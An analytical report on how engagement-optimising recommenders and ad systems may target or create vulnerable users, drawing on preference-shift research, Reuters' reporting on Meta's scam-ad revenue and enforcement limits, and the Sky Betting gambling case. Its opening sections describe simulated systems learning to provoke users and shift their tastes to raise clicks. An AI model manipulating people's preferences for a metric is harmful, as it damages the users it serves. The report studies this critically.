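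In one simulation, five users each received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The simulation assumed, loosely based on studies of social media, that seeing posts from the opposing side made users keener on their own. The system learned to provoke the four users who leaned left or right. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their views, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. It later got more clicks on left-wing posts because these users had become keener on them.

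A simplified example with invented numbers shows why an optimiser can get more clicks overall by showing a user some posts she is less likely to click on. She clicks on 40% of posts from her own side and 10% of posts from the other. Each opposing post she sees raises her click rate on her own side's posts by five percentage points, up to 75%.

| Strategy over 30 posts | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
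| 30 posts from her own side | 30 × 0.40 = 12 |
| 7 opposing posts, then 23 from her own side | 7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 |

Showing the user an opposing post instead of one from her own side lowers expected clicks from 0.40 to 0.10, but adds 0.05 to each later post from her own side. Total clicks therefore rise if more than six such posts follow. A system that optimises only for the immediate click never shows the opposing post. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) describes this kind of long-term incentive as present but hidden from the learner.

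Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that planned ahead with one that looked a single step ahead. Some tastes made their simulated users more predictable and so easier to engage. The planner scored 7.49 on engagement and the one-step system 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, the planner got −0.08 and the one-step system 1.99. Penalising the planner for shifting tastes raised its score on original tastes to 6.21 but lowered its engagement to 5.28. A company that compared the versions on engagement alone would reject the penalised one.

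These studies show what can happen. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the system would act on the incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. Planning ahead is also difficult in practice. When Williams and colleagues tried to train their chatbot over conversations of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to make the harmful behaviour noticeably worse.

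A short horizon does not make a system safe either. The one-step recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less. More importantly, optimising only one step ahead removes much of the incentive to change people but none of the incentive to find those who are already susceptible. The auction that sent the indebted tenant his advert optimised only for the next sign-up, and the chatbot that encouraged 2% of its users was answering a single message.

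It is also hard to specify which changes in people's tastes a system should avoid causing, since some happen for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of a well-behaved system, each of which may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

### Who sees bad adverts on Facebook

On real platforms, the advertiser decides who is eligible to see an advert and the platform's delivery system then chooses among those people, so either can skew the audience. Ali, Goetzen and Mislove (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, tried to separate the two effects. They recorded the adverts that a diverse panel of users saw over three months and asked the users which kinds they found problematic. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see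 problematic adverts, such as scams and clickbait.

Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic adverts, from which Ali and colleagues inferred that Facebook's delivery system played a significant part in the skew towards older people. The inference is sound but limited. These advertisers did not pick out older people through their targeting settings, but they may still have attracted them through the wording of the adverts or the goal they gave the delivery system. For the other 78%, targeting could also have contributed.

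Even where ad delivery caused the skew, susceptibility may not be the reason. For example, if other advertisers bid less to reach older people, a scam advert with a low bid will win more of the ad slots shown to that group, regardless of how they respond to it. Age and ethnicity are also rough stand-ins for vulnerability. A better test would follow individuals, since someone who clicks on one scam advert may well see more.

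### Teenagers who feel bad about their bodies

Meta's researchers came closer to measuring vulnerability itself in an internal study of Instagram, which Reuters reported in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). They asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and how often. Then they sampled by hand what those teenagers had seen over three months. The full story, which the Deccan Chronicle also carried, gives these results:

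| Share of what they saw | 223 teenagers who often felt bad | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Content close to eating disorders, such as posts that judge body types | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Wider group of sensitive content, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, and that teenagers who felt bad might be seeking the material out. But the survey asked about feelings after using Instagram, so some teenagers may have been in the unhappy group because of what they had seen there. The two effects could also reinforce each other.

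Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. That makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, but teenagers can also show interest by pausing on a post. The study shows that the feed delivered more of this material to unhappy teenagers. It does not establish whether the material made them unhappier or whether Meta earned more as a result.

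It also found that Meta's existing screening tools, designed to catch rule-breaking posts, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content, so they could do little to keep it from the teenagers most likely to be hurt by it. A Meta spokesperson said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw.

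### An experiment that could settle it

Singling out vulnerable people can also help them. One reply preferred by Meta's heart-predicting model offered an unhappy user a list of support services. In the auction example, a debt charity's ad would be worth $0.05 per showing if the charity bid $5 per enquiry and the tenant had a 1% chance of enquiring. That is more than the retailer's $0.02 but less than the fraudulent scheme's $0.10. Predicting who is in debt would help both the charity and the scheme, but the scheme would win the auction because it can pay more.

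A decisive experiment would therefore have to measure harm as well as exposure. Researchers would first identify vulnerable people independently of their behaviour on the platform, for instance by asking volunteers about debts or gambling. They would then randomly assign users to the current ranking system or to one with a different objective, such as showing adverts that people say a month later were worth seeing. Both groups would need the same supply of adverts and the same targeting rules. If changing the objective reduced harm much more among vulnerable people than among others, the current objective would be at least partly responsible. If vulnerable people found the same material under both systems, their own interest would be the better explanation.

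Each group would need its own model, trained only on its own users, because a shared model would apply what it learned from one group to the other. Advertisers' budgets would also have to be split, or scammers might spend in one group the money they could not spend in the other. Researchers would have to follow people for months and ask about losses or symptoms that the platform cannot see. Keeping the current system as the comparison would avoid exposing anyone to a version that the researchers expected to be more harmful.

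The largest obstacle for outside researchers is the number of users they would need. If 1.5% of vulnerable users suffered serious harm under the current system and 1% under the alternative, a test would need about 7,700 vulnerable people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the researchers recruit at random, they would need nearly 390,000 users per group. Meta's test of love reactions had random assignment and at least a million prompts for each version. To answer this question, Meta would also have needed to identify the vulnerable users beforehand and check how they were doing months later.

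## What did Meta do when removing scam ads would have cost it revenue?

Outside researchers would struggle to run an experiment on that scale, but Meta's staff had been measuring fraud on its platforms for years. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of investigations based on Meta's internal documents. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the web page for the two reporters' Pulitzer Prize, collects the stories. The documents span about four years and come from divisions including finance, lobbying, engineering and safety. In them, employees estimated how much fraudulent advertising the company was showing and what it would cost to stop.

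The leaked documents are limited evidence because someone chose which ones to pass on and Reuters chose what to quote. Some are forecasts or proposals, which may never have become policy. Meta complained in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* of a "selective view" that covered its efforts to assess the problem but not everything it had done about it.

Later lawsuits add little independent confirmation of the Reuters reporting. The US Virgin Islands repeatedly cited that reporting in its suit, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). In California, County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) relies on an investigation by the county's lawyers and on public documents, largely the Reuters stories.

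### How much fraud Meta thought it was showing

According to the documents, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. The category included adverts for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. Staff estimated that "higher risk" scam adverts alone, those with clear signs of fraud, were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year. That works out at about four showings a day for each of the 3.56 billion daily users that the County of Santa Clara cites, and roughly an eighth of a cent in revenue per showing.

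Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and that the company later arrived at a lower number. The news site Indicator reported that Meta said the true figure was much lower but did not share it. Stone may well be right that the projection was too high, but he also said Meta made it to validate its planned spending against fraud and other abuse, so managers took it seriously enough to plan with it. His objection to the 10.1% also does not address the narrower estimate of $7 billion.

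Some outside evidence suggests that the problem was large. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. This figure can't be used to check the advertising estimates, though, because many scams on Meta's platforms involve no paid advert, such as fake listings on Facebook Marketplace or messages from stolen accounts. Meta's staff estimated that users faced 22 billion of these unpaid scam attempts every day, on top of the adverts.

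According to the documents, users who clicked on scam adverts were likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system is designed to match adverts to users' interests. In the auction example, if the indebted tenant clicks on an advert for one fraudulent investment, his predicted action rate for similar adverts can rise, which gives the next scheme's advert a higher score when it competes to be shown to him. The model may not distinguish between people who click out of desperation and those who click out of curiosity, so it would show both groups more scam adverts.

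The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta knowingly used people's data to help advertisers target vulnerable consumers. The documents that Reuters quoted support a narrower claim, that Meta's staff knew its ordinary personalisation had this effect on people who clicked. It is unknown how many of those people later lost money.

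### Whom Meta banned

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. If the systems accurately rated 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be committing fraud, about 900 would be fraudsters and 100 would be honest, and all 1,000 would keep their accounts.

Any threshold involves a trade-off between two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster, F the harm done by leaving a fraudster in place and H the harm done by banning an honest business. Banning does less expected harm than doing nothing when

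p × F > (1 − p) × H

A 95% threshold makes sense if H is 19 times F, meaning that wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters carry on. That ratio is easy to understand if F includes only the cost to Meta, since fraudsters pay for adverts too, but it is hard to defend if F also includes the victims' losses.

There is no evidence that anyone at Meta chose the number with this formula, and the company could reply that it had milder measures for advertisers below 95%. Honest businesses also suffer when a platform cuts them off. But the County of Santa Clara quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on documents the newspaper reviewed, that Meta put avoiding mistaken takedowns ahead of safety concerns. That is consistent with Meta setting the threshold mainly with advertisers in mind.

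Meta was also slow to act on repeated offences. Under a rule in a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some big spenders, or "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. The documents give only strike counts, so they don't show which group offended at a higher rate. A large advertiser may run thousands of times as many adverts as a small one, so 500 strikes could be a lower rate of offending than eight. A fair rule would compare the share of each advertiser's adverts that break the rules.

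In 2024, Meta found that more than half the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology broke its rules on deceptive practices. The firm was on an internal list of Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide, alongside American Express and BMW. Meta kept it as a customer and charged it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the firm, but did not say when. Reuters tried to visit the address given for the firm's headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

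Some fraud got through for a duller reason, which is that Meta's rules did not cover it. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams in the autumn of 2024. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies, while the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included promotions for fake concert tickets and job adverts from people posing as big technology firms. In April 2025 staff found an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister and had run $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam adverts, and they noted that current policies would not flag it. (Stone said that Meta removed the adverts for other reasons.)

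Better fraud detection would not stop adverts that Meta's rules allow, but Meta writes those rules and decides how much to spend on enforcing them. According to the documents, in 2022 it classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem and acknowledged a "lack of investment" in automated detection. It told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Stone said the company had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam advertising.

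### What a penalty bid does to the auction

In 2024 Meta introduced the penalty bid, its main measure for suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold. Before the auction, Meta estimates the odds that an advertiser is a fraudster, and it makes likely fraudsters pay more to win.

In the earlier auction example, the fraudulent scheme's advert scored $0.100 for a susceptible user and the retailer's scored $0.020. Suppose the platform penalizes the scheme by halving its score (an invented figure). The scheme's advert still wins with $0.050, but because each dollar it offers now counts as fifty cents, it has to pay $0.040 to match the retailer's $0.020, twice what it paid before.

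The table adds a somewhat susceptible user, who has a 0.03% chance of signing up. Arrows point from the auction without a penalty to the auction with one.

| User's predicted sign-up rate | Scheme's score | Winner | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (typical) | $0.010 → $0.005 | Retailer → retailer | $0.010 → $0.005 |
| 0.03% (somewhat susceptible) | $0.030 → $0.015 | Scheme → retailer | $0.020 → $0.015 |
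| 0.1% (very susceptible) | $0.100 → $0.050 | Scheme → scheme | $0.020 → $0.040 |

The penalty raises the predicted rate the scheme needs to win from 0.02% to 0.04%. It spares only users whose predicted rates fall between those two figures, and the tenant's is 0.1%. To protect him, the platform would have to cut the scheme's score by more than four-fifths, and to protect someone twice as susceptible, by more than nine-tenths.

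The scheme's cost per victim rises from $20 to $40, which still leaves a $60 profit if a victim is worth $100. The platform's income falls on the first two users and doubles on the third. The fall is exaggerated because other bidders would keep the price up in a real auction. If the platform banned the scheme instead, the retailer would take the third slot and pay at most $0.020, its full value. The penalty therefore earns the platform at least twice as much from the tenant as a ban would.

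According to the documents, Meta's staff expected the company to sell fewer scam adverts but earn more from those it did sell, which would offset some of the lost revenue. Stone told Reuters that the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after the launch had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

The County of Santa Clara disputes this. It argues that Meta had identified these adverts as likely scams before the auction, so it "need only reject" them to prevent fraud. The county says Meta is instead profiting from them by charging a premium.

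If Stone's test results are accurate, the policy cost Meta a little money, so it was not a scheme to raise revenue. Penalty bids should reduce fraud compared with letting suspected scammers bid on equal terms, but unlike a ban, they leave the most susceptible people exposed and bring in extra money from each showing. The penalty could also work better than the example's arithmetic suggests. A scammer with a fixed budget can afford half as many showings at double the price, and one with thin profits may give up altogether, which would protect even the tenant. We would expect scam reports to fall if some scammers gave up.

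Meta could also have chosen a measure between a surcharge and a ban, such as holding a suspect's adverts until it had checked who was behind them. Of the advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudsters, the one in ten who were honest would have been inconvenienced but not permanently excluded.

### A limit on lost revenue

According to a February document, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue in the first half of 2025. Reuters calculated this limit at about $135 million, out of the $90 billion Meta took in over those six months. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and urged caution.

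When a fraud enforcement team removes a scammer, the lost revenue is a sign that the removal worked, but a revenue guardrail counts it as damage.

The allowance also covered honest adverts that the team blocked by mistake. If a fifth of the lost revenue came from mistakes, only $108 million was left for removing real scams. More accurate detection would have let the team remove more fraud under the same limit. This is one reason it is hard to separate engineering failures at Meta from management decisions.

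An estimated 10.1% of Meta's revenue came from scams and banned goods, so a loss of 0.15% of revenue would allow the team to remove only about one dollar in every 67 of that money. The team may have been able to remove more, because when a scam advert disappears, the next bidder takes its place and pays something. If replacements brought in 90% as much, a net loss of 0.15% would be enough to remove scam adverts worth 1.5% of revenue. How much the team could remove depends largely on whether Meta counted the lost revenue before or after refilling the slots.

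Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. Meta's removal of four fraudulent campaigns earlier in 2025 lends him some support. According to the documents, the campaigns had been bringing in a combined $67 million a month. If Meta had replaced none of that revenue, the loss would have used up a six-month allowance in two months, so either the limit was flexible or the company expected other advertisers to make up most of the difference. Still, the manager's message suggests that the team treated the limit as real, and even a flexible limit can discourage people from proposing expensive measures.

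Meta did plan to reduce the revenue it earned from these adverts. In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with what they called a moderate approach, which concentrated on countries where they feared that regulators would soon act. After the meeting, executives in charge of the integrity teams, the staff who work against fraud and other harm to users, settled on targets for the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods:

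| Year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024 (estimate) | 10.1% |
| End of 2025 | 7.3% |
| End of 2026 | 6% |
| 2027 | 5.8% |

The documents also record a worry that a sudden drop in this income could disrupt the company's business projections. So Meta was planning to keep earning money from adverts that broke its own rules, in amounts it had forecast years ahead.

The County of Santa Clara points out that Meta could meet such targets by increasing its total revenue, without removing any scam adverts. Revenue grew from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025. If income from adverts for scams and banned goods had stayed at its 2024 level of $16.6 billion, growth alone would have reduced its share of revenue from 10.1% to 8.3%, about two-thirds of the way to the 2025 target of 7.3%. If Meta had hit 7.3% for the whole year, it would still have earned $14.7 billion from these adverts.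 That is 12% less than in 2024, although their share of revenue would have fallen by 28%.

The county's point applies more strongly to the last step, from 6% to 5.8%. The amount of money can still rise if total revenue grows by more than about 3.5%, and in 2025 it grew by 22%. Share of revenue is also an awkward measure for a company that uses penalty bids, because charging scammers more per showing pushes the share up even when fewer people see their adverts. A target for the number of showings would have better reflected what users experience.

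### The China team

Meta's business in China was the clearest test of what it could do about scams. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram in China but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its total. According to the documents, Meta calculated that 19% of this revenue, more than $3 billion, came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It believed that roughly a quarter of all adverts for scams and banned products on its platforms came from China.

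Meta sells most of these adverts through 11 large Chinese agencies, which recruit smaller agencies to find advertisers. It pays the large agencies a commission of about 10% and gives their accounts special protection. Meta's automated systems often take down an ordinary advert as soon as they flag it, but a flagged advert from a protected account stays up until a person has reviewed it, which may take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives".

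In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. According to the documents, the share of Meta's revenue from China that came from banned adverts fell from 19% to 9% during the second half of that year.

That drop is too large to be a side effect of growth or Christmas shopping. If income from banned adverts had stayed the same, legitimate advertisers would have had to spend about 2.4 times as much to bring the share down from 19% to 9%. The team's tools very probably worked, but they were expensive. The market supplied 11% of Meta's revenue, so ten percentage points of it came to about 1.1% of the company's total revenue, seven times the 0.15% guardrail that Meta adopted a few months later. Meta would have recovered some of that money as other advertisers bought the space, but a repeat of the campaign would have been hard to fit within the new limit.

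Meta then stopped this work. Managers asked the team to pause because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document from late 2024. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, banned adverts had risen back to about 16% of revenue from China.

Stone, however, said that the team was always meant to be temporary. He also said that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams worldwide, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes a post in which Stone added that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud.

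Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said or what the pivot involved, so the documents do not establish that he closed the team to protect revenue. Stone's explanation could be true, since a company might sensibly fold a regional team into a global one. But if the global effort had replaced the China team's work, the share of banned adverts should have stayed near 9%. Several things changed at once, including the return of new agencies, and there is no comparison group to show which of them caused the rebound. This may not matter much for judging Meta's priorities, since the company chose to make all of these changes.

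In a February 2025 document, managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese adverts up to the standard of the rest of the world and would aim to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta did this to concentrate on the highest-risk harms worldwide. In May, staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking adverts in a single month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high."

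The enforcement team proposed closing only the accounts that human reviewers had found ran overwhelmingly banned adverts. These accounted for $2.8 million of the $28 million. The team still wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. Meta told Reuters that the numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

This exchange is the most direct evidence in the leak that Meta based an enforcement decision on revenue. Staff had already identified the adverts as violations and knew which agencies were responsible, so poor detection cannot explain why the agencies went unpunished. But the exchange involved only a few employees discussing one group of accounts, and it does not show that Meta made every decision this way. The company had, for instance, begun paying Chinese agencies less when they brought in too many bad adverts.

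Rob Leathern, who led Meta's business integrity work until 2019, thought the company had better options. He told Lazarus that there were ways to lower the violation rates, and that a platform measuring how often each partner breaks the rules "can just fire your worst-performing customers". He also argued that scams threaten the business itself, because people who stop trusting adverts respond less to all of them.

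### A reporter's advert

Reuters also tested the system from the outside, which gives some evidence that does not depend on the leak. Its reporter Jeff Horwitz set up a flimsy cryptocurrency website under his own name. In an advert for it, he asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He told three small agencies that he wanted to run adverts that Meta bans. None objected, and each gave him an account for $30 or less. Two of the accounts traced back to large Chinese partners of Meta.

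The adverts ran from the agency accounts for a week in November 2025 and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Nothing stopped them, although Horwitz had found in an earlier trial that Meta's systems immediately shut down flagged adverts from an ordinary account. Three agencies are too few to show how often this works, but the result matches what Meta's staff had written about protected accounts.

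Meta's software also offered to improve the adverts. It generated ten variants with new pictures and text, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Meta suggested that the reporter authorise all of them so it could test them and spend his money on the ones that performed best. He declined because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rules against false statements.

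A general tool for writing persuasive adverts produced that line from a pitch about high returns. Nobody at Meta chose to aim it at people who were short of money, but the testing Meta offered would have kept it if it drew more responses. Even without the line, Horwitz received more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had seen the advert while "up all night looking for work".

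After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted its public directory of recommended partners, which had listed two of the three agencies, and said it was reviewing the programme.

### Whether scam adverts declined

Meta's main evidence of progress is a drop in user reports of scam adverts. Stone said in November 2025 that these reports had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far that year. A month later the company put the fall at more than 50% over 15 months, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*.

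A fall that large probably means something, but complaints are a poor measure of fraud. More convincing scams produce fewer reports, and people may stop reporting when nothing happens. According to the documents, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week in 2023 about fraudsters who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. It said it hoped to reduce that to 75%. Platformer therefore questioned how much anyone should celebrate a decline in reports. That objection is weakened by the fact that the figures cover messages rather than adverts and predate most of the decline.

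Counts of removed adverts are harder still to interpret. They rise both when a company gets better at catching scams and when more scammers turn up. They also can't be compared directly with the 15 billion showings a day, because one advert may appear thousands of times and another may never appear. Platformer compared Meta's 134 million with the 415 million scam adverts that Google removed in 2024 and took the difference as a sign that Meta was doing worse, but it could equally mean that Google had more scams to remove.

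By December 2026 Meta was reporting 159 million removals in a year. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported that the European Commission had nevertheless provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe the problem was, and that Meta "firmly" rejected the finding.

A better measure would be the share of all ad impressions that are fraudulent, estimated from a random sample that independent reviewers check by hand. Platformer noted that no platform publishes how common scams are. Meta's staff had an estimate of daily scam ad impressions in December 2024, and the company could release the same figure for each year since.

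## What happens when the most valuable customers may be the ones being harmed?

People who fell for scam adverts on Meta's platforms mostly lost their money elsewhere, where Meta had no record of it. An online gambling company records every deposit and bet, and its revenue from each customer is whatever that customer loses. The product is legal, and only a minority of customers come to serious harm. But the heavy, frequent betting that makes someone look like an excellent customer can also be a sign of addiction.

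### Heavy spenders and harmed spenders

The UK government's gambling white paper of April 2023 found "good evidence" that advertising had a "disproportionate impact" on people who already had gambling problems, according to the House of Commons Library (2024). The share of the industry's revenue that comes from these people is harder to establish. Companies know how much each account loses but not which customers are addicted. Surveys can screen for addiction, but people misremember or understate their losses, and those with the most severe problems may not respond.

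Revenue from heavy gamblers is easy to confuse with revenue from harmed ones. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 customers, 950 lose £10 a month and 50 lose £300. The 50 heavy gamblers are 5% of customers and bring in 61% of revenue. If 20 of them are addicted, 24% of revenue comes from addicted heavy gamblers. If 40 are, the share is 49%, but the company's accounts would look the same.

A figure for the top 5% of accounts also leaves out people who get into trouble after losing smaller sums, and people who spread their losses across several companies and so look like moderate customers at each one. Researchers would get a more reliable estimate by screening a random sample of account holders for addiction and, with their permission, matching the answers to their losses at every company they use.

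A man who later sued Sky Betting and Gaming lost more than £45,000 with the company over almost ten years, his lawyer told Insurance Journal (2025). That is about £375 a month, as much as the company would take from 37 or 38 customers who each lost £10 a month.

### What Sky Betting recorded about one customer

The English courts call the man RTM to protect his identity. His case, *RTM v Bonne Terre*, is named after one of the companies behind Sky Betting and covers roughly 2017 and 2018. By his account, he had run out of money, was paying off loans, and put any winnings straight back into gambling. "All I wanted to do was gamble," he said, according to Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler*. He began to consider suicide.

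Sky Betting held around 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously, according to *High Court*, a report in Computer Weekly. Its staff used this data to build propensity models. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes three models from the evidence:

- One predicted whether a customer who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them.
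- Another predicted whether a bingo player would try side games.
- A third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" on a particular product, so that the company could improve its offers to them.

A team looking for addiction might well have started with the same list of abnormally active customers.

The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, described "something of a continuous feedback loop using customers' responses". When RTM responded to an offer, the company used his response to help choose its next offers. He responded readily, even while he was already playing. In August 2018, the company selected him for 114 email campaigns, or nearly four a day. He alleged that he received an average of two marketing emails a day.

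Sky Betting also had a system for stopping marketing to customers at risk of harm. As the judge described it, the company's modelling classed RTM as a "high value" customer but never as risky enough for that system to stop his marketing. On his modest income, he could not realistically have set off its financial triggers, even if he had gambled all the money he could find or borrow. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. Their concession does not establish how many customers were in both groups.

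Sky Betting eventually suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database. By then it had been sending him marketing for more than a year.

None of this shows that anyone at Sky Betting set out to find addicts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, investigated the company's use of advertising cookies in early 2023. It found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, but reprimanded it for using the cookies without consent.

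### Why a value model and a harm model can disagree

A value model predicts how much money a customer will bring in, and a harm model predicts how likely they are to be in trouble. Both can learn from the same behaviour. The left-hand column below comes from RTM's case, and the other two give plausible readings of it.

| Behaviour | What it suggests to a marketing team | What it suggests to a safer-gambling team |
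|---|---|---|
| Puts winnings straight back into play | Will keep spending | Cannot stop while ahead |
| Plays several products for long periods | Likely to try another product | Gambling is taking over his time |
| Accepts offers while already playing | Responds well, so send more | Offers may be prolonging a binge |

The value model and the harm model may each predict their own quantity accurately but differ because engineers trained them on different labels. A value model's label could be the customer's losses over the next few months, which the company has for every account. Harm is much harder to label. A company might use self-exclusion, where customers ask to be barred from gambling, but someone who borrows heavily and tells nobody would then count as unharmed in the training data. The harm model would therefore get better at identifying customers who self-exclude than at identifying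 harmed customers who don't.

Predicting a customer's lifetime value instead of a few months' losses does not necessarily remove the conflict. A customer who loses £500 a month for 18 months and then has to stop brings in £9,000, while one who happily loses £20 a month for ten years brings in £2,400. A company that looked ten years ahead would still prefer the first.

Even with two perfect models, someone would still have to decide how much harm matters relative to revenue. The figures below are invented.

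| For one week of offers | Typical customer | Heavy gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | £2 | £40 |
| Chance that the offers cause serious harm | 0.05% | 3% |
| Expected cost if each case counts as £200 | £0.10 | £6 |
| Expected cost if each case counts as £2,000 | £1 | £60 |

The £200 might represent what a case of serious harm costs the company in complaints, fines and lost business, while the £2,000 also includes some of the harm to the customer. At £200, it pays to send the offers to both customers, but at £2,000 the company should send them only to the typical customer. The decision for the heavy gambler changes at about £1,333, which is £40 divided by 3%. The company can't work out the right price from data on bets.

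A company can set such a price without writing it down, by choosing a risk threshold. If it stops marketing to people only when their chance of serious harm is at least 5%, the heavy gambler in the table keeps getting offers. For someone who brings in an extra £40 a week, that threshold amounts to pricing a case of serious harm at £800.

Another problem with Sky Betting's financial triggers was that the same loss can be trivial for one person and ruinous for another. Suppose marketing stops when a customer loses £3,000 in a month. A surgeon who takes home £12,000 could reach that limit without hardship, and the offers would stop. A man who takes home £1,600 and borrows another £600 could lose all of it every month and still get offers, because he would never reach the limit.

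Setting the limit as a share of income would work better, but the company would have to find out what its customers earn, and many of them would reasonably object. It could also use behaviour it can already see, such as playing for long sessions and betting winnings again immediately.

RTM counted as high value at a level of spending too low to set off Sky Betting's safety triggers. The value rating may have depended on more than spending, so the two thresholds aren't strictly comparable. Still, a customer could evidently spend enough to attract intensive marketing without spending enough to make it stop.

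A harm check that runs last and can remove anyone from a mailing list overrides the value model whenever it flags someone, but only if the mailing system applies the removals. In November 2021 Sky Betting emailed an offer of 100 free spins to 41,395 people who had self-excluded, and had to pay £1.17 million, according to the Gambling Commission's *£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers* (2022). The company didn't need a model to identify these people, because they had asked it to bar them.

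The same offer went to 249,159 people who had unsubscribed from the sender's emails. That looks more like a faulty mailing list than an attempt to reach addicts. RTM's case is harder to attribute to a malfunction, because the triggers may have worked as their designers intended.

### Why an addiction case turned on tick boxes

Lopez (2026) points out in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that English courts have repeatedly refused to impose a general duty of care on gambling companies. (Lopez is a partner at the law firm that represented Sky Betting.) RTM sued Sky Betting under data protection and privacy law instead. Companies generally need a person's consent before they place cookies on a device or send marketing emails. That consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove it.

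Sky Betting argued that RTM had taken deliberate steps to consent. In April 2017 he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. The company's records indicated that he opted in to marketing on 26 July, and its emails began two days later. In April 2018 he ticked boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted new terms and a new privacy notice, and chose to "continue with my current preferences" for marketing. RTM said that he hadn't read the privacy notice and couldn't remember opting in.

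On 23 January 2025, Collins Rice ruled for RTM. She held that consent has three strands:

1. what the person actually understood and wanted
2. if that falls short, whether the person freely chose to agree without engaging with the details
3. whether the company has good enough evidence of consent

She accepted that RTM had wanted, perhaps even craved, the marketing. But she found that his consent came from the same compulsion as his gambling, so it was not free enough to count as valid consent. She called this possibly "a fine balance" and, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) notes, confined the decision to the facts of the case.

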